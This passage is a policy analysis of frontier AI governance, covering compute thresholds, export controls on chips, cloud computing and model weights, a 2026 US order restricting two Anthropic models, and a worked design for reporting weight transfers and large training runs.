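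*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast the effect across the industry. It estimated the total stock of AI computing and the share available for training, then divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence. The number of models above each fixed threshold the paper examined grew at an accelerating rate. The median forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the database behind them leaves out some models.

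The two ranges suggest that raising the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, would cut the number of models covered by only about half. A regulator that did this would soon have to raise the threshold again.

Still, 306 models is a manageable number, since it accumulated over many years and the British screening unit received more than four times as many filings in 2025–26 alone. A notification rule at 10²⁵ operations is unlikely to overwhelm regulators before 2029. The growing number of models above the threshold is a bigger problem when crossing it brings expensive obligations or makes an investment illegal, because the rule then burdens more and more developers that are no longer at the frontier.

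A threshold could instead move with the industry, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest known run. That would exclude ordinary models. But a developer might not know where the threshold was if a competitor kept its largest run secret, and an investor would know even less. The rule would also stop covering a dangerous model as soon as someone else trained one with much more computing.

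### What the number misses

The progress that pushes more models over a fixed threshold also allows capable models to stay below it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, a capability that requires 10²⁵ operations today would require 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. If a regulator raises the threshold to exclude ordinary models, more models with capabilities that were recently at the frontier therefore go unreported.

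Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. Ansari lists four methods that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and using more computing power when the model runs.

Distillation, training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, is a particular problem for these rules. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that developers can now calculate when distillation is worthwhile and how to do it efficiently, which lowers the computing needed for a given capability. The paper also says that small, powerful models reduce the resources that people with bad intentions need.

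A model with 8 billion parameters might learn from a trillion tokens written by a stronger model with a trillion parameters. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, which is below every threshold in the table. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no learning step, so writing the training text takes another 2 × 10²⁴. The AI Act's introductory text counts the generation of artificial training data, which brings the total to about 2.05 × 10²⁴, still well below 10²⁵. Under the American rule, the total exceeds the 10²³ threshold only if the text generation counts. Neither total includes the computing used to train the stronger model, although much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

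Computing used to run a model after training is even harder to include in a threshold. A model can do better without further training by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning at length before answering. The thresholds ignore this computing, as Ansari points out, and the amounts are large. At two operations per parameter per token, running a model has taken as much computing as training it once the model has processed three times its training tokens, or 45 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter example. A popular model could reach that total quickly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four operations in use for every one in training, and predicts that the share in use will rise further.

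*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests repairing the rules by covering all models above 10²⁶ operations, plus those above a lower figure such as 10²⁴ if their developers have trained them to benefit from large amounts of computing when they run. This keeps the calculation simple, and the rules would cover the 70-billion-parameter model if it had that training. But developers now train most leading models this way, so the lower figure would in practice apply to nearly all of them.

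*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a score, which it calls imperfect, that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computing and computing per answer. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth as much computing as another would get the same score if it used ten times as much per answer. The score is reasonable as a description of what a model can do, but it would be awkward as a legal test. Customers can decide how much computing to use per answer long after the developer has filed, and anyone who buys a copy of the model's weights can choose any amount.

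### Is compute a good first filter?

The best argument for a compute threshold is practical. The operation count is available before training ends, and officials can check it against chips and electricity bills. A furniture retailer with a licensed chatbot could apply the threshold without a lawyer. Capability tests measure the risk more directly, but they come later, cost more and give results that depend on the tester's effort. Even the researchers Ansari cites who are more sympathetic to thresholds accept that capability evaluations and monitoring are needed as well.

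Critics can object that training compute was always only loosely related to danger, and that the relationship has weakened as developers rely more on distillation and inference-time compute. That objection holds against any rule that treats every model below the compute threshold as safe.

The objection is weaker when crossing the threshold requires only a short report, because the threshold can then be set low. If the computing needed for a capability halved every year, it would take almost seven years to fall from 10²⁵ operations to 10²³. Setting the threshold at 10²³ would give officials that long to notice the change, but they would also receive more reports on harmless models. A low threshold for a ban would be much more expensive, because each harmless model above it would mean a lost investment rather than a form costing up to $26,100.

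Regulators also have to keep the figure current. The American rule requires the Treasury to assess its compute thresholds periodically and update them as appropriate, and the Commission can amend the European threshold. Neither has yet changed its 10²⁵ figure, and the Treasury's first major revision would remove the numbers from its rule.

Compute thresholds also give officials very little information about deals, because they measure only the computation used to train a model. Two investors might each buy a stake in a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. One could be a pension fund with no access to the developer's technology, and the other a rival that gets a board seat and a copy of the weights. The training compute is the same in both cases. A rule for frontier AI transactions can use it to identify developers worth watching, but the rule needs other tests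 to distinguish the pension fund from the rival.

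## Reporting transfers of chips, rented computing and model weights

Someone who wants a frontier model without buying a stake in an AI company can buy chips and train one, rent the computing power, or obtain a copy of a finished model. Chips are shipped in crates, and cloud companies keep hourly billing records, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up roughly two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

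The United States has tried to control all three, but several of its measures are unfinished or unenforced:

| Measure | Effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced AI chips | Exporters need permission to sell to China and some other buyers | In force |
| Due Diligence Rule | Chip factories and packaging firms must vet customers and file reports | In force in mid-2026 |
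| Chip Security Act | Exporters would have to report diverted chips | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Cloud customer-identification rule | Cloud providers would identify foreign customers and report some training runs | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never adopted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export law would cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026, still a bill in June |
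| Control on closed model weights | Developers would need a licence to export certain weights | Unenforced since May 2025, not formally repealed by mid-2026 |
| Commerce order on two Anthropic models | Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access | Issued on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |
| Pre-release access framework | Developers may show new models to the government early | Reportedly complete in August 2026, unpublished in October |

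### Permission to sell chips

An American exporter needs a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a buyer that is in China or has its headquarters there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides on applications, used to presume that it would refuse them. Since January 2026 it has judged applications for some chips case by case, provided that the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

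The bureau has nine days for an initial review of an application, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It may then consult other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. The bureau must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time when, for example, an exporter is answering questions.

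An application lists the buyer, the product and its intended use, and the exporter files shipment details electronically when the goods leave. After delivery, exporters have no general duty to report where a chip is or who is using it. The Due Diligence Rule, which the bureau published in January 2025, added reporting duties and a customer-vetting form, but mainly for the companies that make and package chips.

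Officials themselves made 1,840 checks on buyers in fiscal 2025, all but 54 after the goods had shipped, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. That is about one check for every 17 licence applications, spread over every kind of controlled product and 73 countries. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are right, officials looking only at the sales paperwork would have seen Southeast Asian customers.

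The Chip Security Act tried to close this gap. As introduced, the bill would have required a way to verify a chip's location, and exporters would have had to tell the bureau when they learned that a chip had been moved, passed on or tampered with. This duty would produce few unnecessary reports because it applies only when something has gone wrong, but it would not cover problems that exporters miss because they never check.

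Exporters can already disclose violations voluntarily, which may help them avoid prosecution. The German manufacturer Bosch did so and paid a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure.

When the government drops a licence requirement, it no longer receives licence applications. In July 2026 the bureau gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that month, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), that the change gave the Emirati AI company G42 access to advanced chips without a licence. Shipment records remain, but they don't give officials a chance to question the buyer before the chips are shipped.

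### Why licence applications got stuck

Chip exporters have complained of long waits since early 2025. The bureau's workload, speed and staffing are all partly public, so this is a rare chance to test whether the number of filings overwhelms an authority that handles AI technology.

| | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | not available | about 30,500 |
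| Average processing time | not available | 38 days | 60 days | 62 days |
| Posts in the licensing branch | 217 | not available | 218 | not available |

The workload and staffing figures up to 2024 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The bureau's licensing branch gained one post in eleven years while applications rose 53%. In 2023 there were about 174 applications per post, up from 114 a decade earlier, but the average application took only 38 days. In 2025 officials processed a fifth fewer applications, and the average was 62 days. Volume is therefore a poor explanation for the 2025 delays, unless far more applications arrived than officials finished. The bureau's report does not give the number received, which Warren's letter asked for.

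Staff losses fit the fall in output better. Tom's Hardware reports that the bureau has lost a fifth of its licensing staff. If the 218 posts fell by a fifth, 30,500 applications would come to about 175 per post, almost exactly the 2023 rate. The match is partly coincidence, since the branch also writes regulations and some of its posts were already vacant. The 43-day government shutdown also reduced output. If officials had processed nothing during the shutdown and kept to the 2023 pace for the rest of the year, they would have finished about 33,500 applications, so the shutdown explains at most 60% of the drop.

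By the bureau's own figures, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, under the previous administration, so neither staff losses nor the shutdown explains the timing of the slowdown. Warren compares 62 days in 2025 with 38 in 2023, which leaves out 2024 and makes the current leadership look responsible. Outsiders cannot easily tell why the average had risen by 2024, because the bureau had still not released its report for that year when Warren asked for it.

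The 62-day average also makes the bureau look faster than it is, because it covers only applications that officials have finished. If they decided 90 applications in 40 days each and left ten untouched all year, the published average would be 40 days. Some applications have been pending for one to two years, according to a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026).

Policy seems to account for the longest waits. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that the bureau put new applications on hold during a policy review in February 2025, which left it with a backlog. The bureau lifted and reinstated the hold several times that spring. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage, awaiting guidance from the bureau's leaders. Firms that named China as a main market reported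 a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. The CSIS survey had only 31 respondents, mostly in the chip industry, and the comparison is between groups of 20 and seven firms. Exporters with a grievance were also more likely to reply.

Tom's Hardware reports that licences for chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required matching investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each licence individually.

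Some of the delay comes from how departments share information. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that they sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the formal dispute process, which let them see everything the bureau knew about the buyer. Better access to the bureau's files would remove those disputes without more staff or fewer applications.

The licensing queue is weak evidence that a broad duty to file overwhelms officials, because policy probably explains the worst delays and staff losses probably explain some of the general slowness. The important difference for a reporting rule is that an exporter cannot ship until officials answer, whereas a report like those on American investment in China does not delay the transaction.

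Congress is asking for better figures on export licensing. An August 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report yearly on end-use checks and on licence applications involving blacklisted companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). An amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed quarterly reports on all licence processing.

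### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them by the hour in Virginia or Malaysia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. But in May 2025 the bureau warned that a licence might be needed in some cases where chips would train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China.

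In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have recorded each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and checked who really owned the account. The proposal would separately have required a report within 15 days when a foreign customer's purchase could let it train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

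The identification duty would have covered a very large number of accounts without overloading officials with reports, because providers would have kept the records until officials asked for them. The training reports would have gone straight to the government, but few customers rent enough computing to require one. Those reports depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The identification duty was based on a separate order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still adopt it.

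A provider knows who pays, what type of chips the customer rents, how many and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. It usually cannot see the customer's code or data, particularly if the customer encrypts them, and may not know whether the chips are training a model or running one.

A provider can therefore use billing records to rule out that a customer crossed a given threshold. A customer that rents the 10,000 A100 processors in the earlier example for 58 days could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the provider can be sure it did not cross 10²⁶ on those machines. But the provider cannot tell whether the customer crossed 10²⁵, because the chips run below their rated speed and the customer might have used them half the time to answer users' questions.

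A customer can also divide its work among several providers. If it trains three parts of a system with three companies, each company sees a third of the computing, and only an authority that receives all three records can add them up. A foreign buyer might instead rent through an American company. The 2024 draft addressed this with questions about an account's owners, but the answers are harder to check now that American companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN.

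The Remote Access Security Act would instead extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the House's passage of the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. The Act would let Commerce require licences for rented chips, but officials would still need something like the 2024 records to know who was renting them.

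### The control on closed weights

The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list in its last week, through the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. The control, coded 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule divided countries into three groups. Exports to the closest allies would not have needed a licence, and the bureau would have presumed approval for most other countries and refusal for countries such as China. The licence requirement would also have made some foreign investors file with CFIUS.

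On 13 May 2025, two days before full compliance was due, the bureau announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. According to Miller & Chevalier, the rule's text, including its control on model weights, was still in the federal regulations in mid-2026, though the bureau planned to remove it by the end of September.

The control left out open-weight models because a licence can do little once the weights are public. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers "lose control" when they publish weights.

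### What counts as a transfer

Export law was designed for goods that leave one place and arrive in another. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, and a developer that serves a popular model copies its weights constantly. Suppose a company runs its model on 2,000 servers and updates it every month. If each copy counted as a transfer, the company would file 24,000 reports a year, almost all of them useless to officials. That is about 18 times as many reports as the whole British screening system received in 2025–26.

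Under the British Act, the test for assets is whether somebody becomes able to use them. This is also too broad for model weights, because a literal reading might cover every new subscriber to a chatbot.

A better definition is that **a weight transfer happens when someone outside the developer gains a copy of the weights, or the practical ability to make one.** Outsiders here include separate companies in the same corporate group, but not employees doing their jobs. Here is how the definition and American export rules would treat the main cases, assuming that the government controls the weights:

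| Event | American export rules | Transfer under this definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copies weights between its own American data centres | Not an export | No |
| The developer copies weights to its own data centre abroad | An export | No, but the location may matter |
| A customer or cloud company hosts the model | An export if the machines are abroad | Only if the host can copy the weights |
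| A customer licenses a copy | An export if the copy goes abroad | Yes |
| A foreign engineer in California works on the weights | Probably an export to the engineer's home country | No, unless the engineer takes a copy |
| The developer publishes the weights | Generally outside the rules | Yes, to everyone at once |
| A thief copies the weights | A violation by the thief | Yes, without the developer's consent |
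| A customer sends prompts to the running model | Disputed | No |

Hosting is the hardest of these to classify. A bank may want to run the model on its own machines to keep its data in-house. If the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the keys, the bank can use the model but cannot easily copy the weights. If the bank's administrators can read the weights file, they can copy it, and the developer has made a transfer whatever the contract calls it. Classifying a hosting arrangement therefore requires checking the machines, not just reading the contract.

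The definition also deliberately excludes a developer moving its own weights to another country, since no new organisation gains a copy. But a foreign government might seize the machines or compel local staff to hand over the file. A rule could require developers to list the countries where they keep their weights and update the list a few times a year, without reporting each copy.

Reports of open releases and thefts need different timing from reports of sales. A report on open weights is useful only before publication, because afterwards anyone may have a copy. A developer can report a theft only after discovering it, which may take months or never happen. Requiring developers to report suspected theft quickly would at least let officials warn other developers and look for the stolen copy.

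Distillation can pass on much of a model's capability without a reportable transfer. The new model is trained on the original model's answers, which any customer can obtain, so the original weights are never transferred.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to a running AI model for the first time, in a letter about Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) notes that this included foreigners living in the United States.

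Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it cannot reliably sort its users by nationality. If it had already verified its customers' nationality, it could perhaps have kept serving Americans, although a business customer may have foreign staff using its account.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the bureau tell a particular company, immediately and without public consultation, that it needs a licence. The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other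 public models could also find.

It is unclear whether using the models was an export at all. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but only if it amounts to a "release". Letting Anthropic's foreign engineers work directly with the weights probably meets that test. It is much harder to argue this for ordinary users, who send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the model's weights, code or design. The Harvard essay notes that the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

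Commerce could answer that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as possession of its weights. The Harvard paper counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, yet the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States does not cover finished programs. This seems the better reading of the existing text, but it is less satisfying as security policy, because Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories copy capabilities by querying its models on a large scale.

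A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the government relaxed it within days. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a letter that let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June and that access began returning the next day.

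The order controlled what people could do with a model but did not address who held a copy. Reddie sees this as part of a wider shift from regulating things to regulating their use. A reporting rule can track transfers of weights between holders, but its reports would be useless if it counted hundreds of millions of users as recipients. Safeguards and monitoring should address misuse by people who only send prompts.

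### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

Ten days before the order, the President had issued Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Executive Order 14409 says it does not authorise any mandatory licensing.

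Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, which published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, it reportedly had approval for a wide launch. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what had just happened to Anthropic.

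That is plausible, though two companies in one summer are weak evidence of a system. The government also gave a specific reason for acting against Anthropic, and the framework did not exist at the time. But for a developer deciding whether to cooperate, the legal label matters less than what might happen if it refuses.

The earlier filing calculation gives a rough idea of how much delay a developer would accept to avoid a shutdown. Suppose it believes that staying out of the framework carries a 5% chance of an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's. Its expected loss is 0.9 days of sales, so it should accept a delay of less than one day to avoid that risk. It would be willing to share a model if officials could test it while the developer finished its own checks, but it would not wait 30 days unless it also feared a longer ban or a lasting loss of customers.

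The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

If the threshold is secret, developers have good reason to ask about models that turn out not to be covered. Officials could probably handle the questions, since so few companies are at the frontier. The secrecy is a bigger problem for everyone else, because neither Congress nor investors can tell whether a model that should have been covered was missed. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, published or classified, should only be a first screen, and that officials should also consider dangerous capabilities, changes after training and how a developer releases a model. The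 executive order covers some of these factors, but developers are not asked to report weights that they license to a customer, host abroad or lose to theft.

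## A worked design for compute and model-weight reporting

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on large AI models, never adopted, would have covered more than training runs and computing clusters. The executive order behind it also told the department to ask who owned and possessed the model weights and how developers protected them. A fuller rule could build on these requirements and borrow from investment screening, bank reporting and merger control, although the evidence is much better for some of its parts than for others.

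### What a broader rule gains and loses

Officials need to find dangerous transfers of weights or computing in time to act. The number they find is the product of three terms:

risky transfers detected = risky transfers × share reported × chance that officials recognise a reported one

In a year with 20 risky transfers, officials detect nine if developers report half of them and officials recognise 90% of those reported. Broader wording in the reporting rule raises the share reported, but it also gives officials more to read, which can make them less likely to recognise a risky transfer.

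The last two terms can each cover several steps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how an AI incident gets into a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to pick up the report and judge it in scope. If 90% of incidents got through each of these six steps, only about 53% would reach the database. Some thefts of model weights would go unreported in a similar way, because a developer can't report a theft it never noticed.

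Suppose a government is choosing between two reporting rules, and 20 risky transfers take place each year. All the numbers in this comparison are invented. The narrow rule covers licences of the most capable models and brings in 200 reports, which cover ten of the risky transfers. The broad rule adds smaller models, hosting contracts and research partnerships, and brings in 2,000 reports, which cover 16 of the risky transfers. A full review recognises a risky transfer 90% of the time, and officials who can't review everything pick reports at random.

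The table also shows what happens if officials first sort the reports by computer. The sorter flags 80% of the risky reports and 10% of the harmless ones. Officials review the flagged reports first and then a random selection of the rest.

| Full reviews a year | Narrow rule | Narrow, sorted | Broad rule | Broad, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
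| 500 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 1,250 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| 2,000 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

If officials don't sort the reports, they must be able to review more than 1,250 a year for the broad rule to detect more risky transfers than the narrow one. The 1,800 extra reports contain six risky transfers, or one in 300, compared with one in 20 under the narrow rule. When officials are already at full capacity, each extra report they read replaces one that was more likely to involve a risky transfer, so the broad rule can do harm even without the "crying wolf" effect.

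Sorting greatly reduces the number of reviews needed for the broad rule to outperform the narrow one. With 200 reviews, the sorted broad rule detects 10.9 risky transfers, compared with 9 for the narrow rule. With 100 reviews, the narrow rule is better even when officials sort both sets of reports. A new authority should therefore start with a narrow rule and widen it once it has enough staff and has tested its sorter.

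Even a narrow duty to report could considerably raise the share of deals reported. In Britain, where nobody has to report asset deals, parties reported only 40% of the few deals outside academic research that officials later called in for review.

### A rule in outline

A workable rule would treat the main events like this:

| Event | What to file | When |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gains a copy of covered weights, or the practical ability to make one | Short form | Five working days before |
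| The same, but the recipient is high-risk | Full application | Before, with no transfer until officials approve |
| The developer publishes covered weights | Short form | 30 days before |
| Someone steals weights or makes a serious attempt | Incident report | Within seven days |
| The developer copies weights between its own machines, or plans a large training run | Summary | Every quarter |
| A cloud customer appears to be training a very large model | Short form from the provider | Within 15 days |
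| People send prompts to a model, or a host runs it without being able to copy it | Nothing | |

Purchases of shares in developers would stay with investment screening.

The design would cover the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and of any version made from its unpublished weights. There is good evidence that a numerical threshold removes doubt about which models are covered, since developers can calculate their own totals, but weaker evidence that it picks out the dangerous models. Officials should be able to handle the volume of reports. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If each gained four new outside holders a year, an invented figure, officials would receive 660 short forms a year, half the number of filings that Britain's screening unit received in 2025–26.

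Officials also need the power to examine transfers below the reporting threshold, such as a license for a small model tuned to find software flaws. American competition authorities kept their power to investigate small mergers after 2001 but almost stopped using it. The law should therefore require a minimum number of inquiries into below-threshold transfers each year, perhaps 20. The merger evidence is a strong reason not to rely on the power alone, but the minimum is untested.

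The threshold should lapse every year unless ministers renew or replace it. The $10,000 threshold for American cash reports has not changed since 1972, which is strong evidence that a threshold with no expiry date will go unrevised. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 (plausibly 61 to 528) by 2030. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would capture a steadier number, a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Ministers could use that ratio to set each year's threshold and publish the result as a specific number of operations, so that nobody has to guess how much compute a competitor used. Models already covered should stay covered until officials release them, because their weights do not become safer when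 a rival trains a larger model.

### Routine transfers and the few that should wait

The short form would name the model and the recipient, and state where the copy is held, who can read the weights file, and whether the recipient may pass the weights on. Developers should file it before they hand over the copy, whereas Americans who invest in Chinese AI companies can file up to 30 days after investing.

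Prior clearance would apply only to recipients that are on a government blacklist, controlled by a listed country, or unable to meet a published security standard. If 5% of the 660 transfers were in this group, officials would receive 33 full applications a year. The argument for making these transfers wait is that weights are hard to recover once sent, but it is not based on data.

A deadline after which silence counts as approval would weaken the requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework on similar grounds. Under that framework, developers would have to submit models for government testing but could release them if the testers missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind only "in proportion to" the testers' capacity. Keeping the group small would protect better against long waits.

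A high-risk recipient could qualify for the short form by accepting inspections and reporting duties of its own. The AI Diffusion Rule offered a similar exchange for chips, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule capped chip imports for most countries, but the caps could rise if providers met strict security and reporting standards. The government abandoned enforcement before full compliance was due, so there is little evidence on how many would have accepted the exchange.

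Some developers will still be unsure, most often about whether a host can copy the weights. They should be able to ask officials and get a binding answer within ten working days, which officials would later publish without names. French advance rulings moderately support this approach, because most firms that asked did not need a full filing, although fewer asked the following year.

### Small pieces and repeated copies

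A developer with 2,000 servers and monthly updates would file four summaries a year instead of 24,000 reports. Each summary would list the countries where it keeps weights, the outside hosts and any changes in who can copy the file. The Commerce Department's quarterly system would have let a company with no changes confirm that. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or at least 333 hours each. Although that is a lot of time for a form, it is very little for a company that trains frontier models. On these figures, summaries are much better than individual reports, but nobody has tested the quarterly system because the department had run only a one-off mandatory survey, in January 2024.

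Officials also have to add small transfers together. If a developer sends a weights file in ten parts, whether to one company or to ten subsidiaries of the same group, the rule should count the parts as one transfer once the recipients could assemble a working copy.

Rented computing is harder to add up when a customer splits a training run among several cloud providers. Each provider can see how much data its machines exchange with outside addresses, but according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), such runs will probably be hard to detect unless providers share information.

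One way to catch runs split across providers is to set the providers' reporting threshold well below the size of run that officials want to find. If officials are looking for runs of 10²⁶ operations and each provider reports customers who pass 10²⁵ in a year, a customer needs at least ten providers to avoid being reported. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, controlled most data centres outside China that could train large models. Splitting a run ten ways would therefore mean using smaller providers as well.

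Lowering the threshold further could soon trigger reports on ordinary businesses. About 1,000 A100 processors at full rated speed perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, but 10²⁴ takes only about 100, which a medium-sized business might rent to run a chatbot. Even at 10²⁵, providers should report only customers who seem to be training a model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that they look for usage that doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose, such as signs of training where the customer had described only running a model. Bank data support this use of judgement, since suspicious activity reports are far more likely than automatic cash reports to start an investigation. But relying on judgement also brings back some defensive reporting.

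Theft reports need a similar rule for repeated events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Some financial regulators make firms combine incidents to find a common cause, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A developer that suffers 300 break-in attempts from one group in a month should likewise file one report, which it can update.

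California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report stolen weights if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", as Sidhu and colleagues quote it. A theft that hurt nobody would fall outside that part of the definition. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, has a better test. It covers theft whether or not anyone has been hurt, as well as attempts that the developer thinks could credibly have succeeded. It allows seven days for a first report.

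### Sorting reports by machine

In the comparison of broad and narrow rules, the sorter flags about 211 of the 2,000 reports, and only 13 of those are risky. Officials should therefore treat a flag as a reason to read a report, not as evidence against the parties. Failing to flag a risky report is the more serious error. With 200 reviews a year, the sorter has to catch about 65% of risky reports for the broad rule to detect more than the narrow one.

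Experience with automatic monitoring elsewhere is a reason for caution. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that large numbers of alerts create a heavy workload for the staff who check them. The incidents were mostly technical failures, though, and a deal report is a different kind of document.

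A sorter trained on past decisions will favour the kinds of cases that officials already recognise. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* finds a similar bias in public databases, which are more likely to include dramatic incidents with vocal, English-speaking victims than slow, diffuse harm. Developers may also learn which wording avoids a flag. Fixed rules can limit both problems, for instance by sending every report about a first-time recipient to an official.

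Checking a random sample of unflagged reports is a poor way to measure the sorter's errors when risky transfers are rare. In the example, 1,789 unflagged reports contain about three risky ones. A sample of 100 would contain none of them about five times in six, even though the sorter was missing a fifth of all risky reports. Officials would learn more by planting realistic test reports. If the sorter flagged 40 out of 50, they could estimate that it catches 80%, give or take 11 percentage points, but only for the kinds of danger that the test writers thought of.

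### Keeping the reports safe

A database of where every frontier developer keeps its weights, who can copy them and how the developer guards them would be very useful to a thief. The Commerce Department called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on storing it. Under its draft, companies would email their first notices and get instructions later on how to submit more detailed answers.

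Legal secrecy is the easier part of protecting these reports. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" security risks before passing them on, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The House bill would also exempt reports from disclosure, but it would require the Commerce Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of every report, within 48 hours if the danger was continuing. Each office would then hold information a spy might want.

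A safer system would collect less information. The authority needs to know which organisation holds which model, and to keep that information for years so that officials can link transfers to the same recipient. It doesn't need a copy of the developer's security plans, because inspectors can read them on the developer's premises. The central database could also identify data centres by code numbers, with their addresses kept on a separate system, so that a thief who broke into one system would learn much less.

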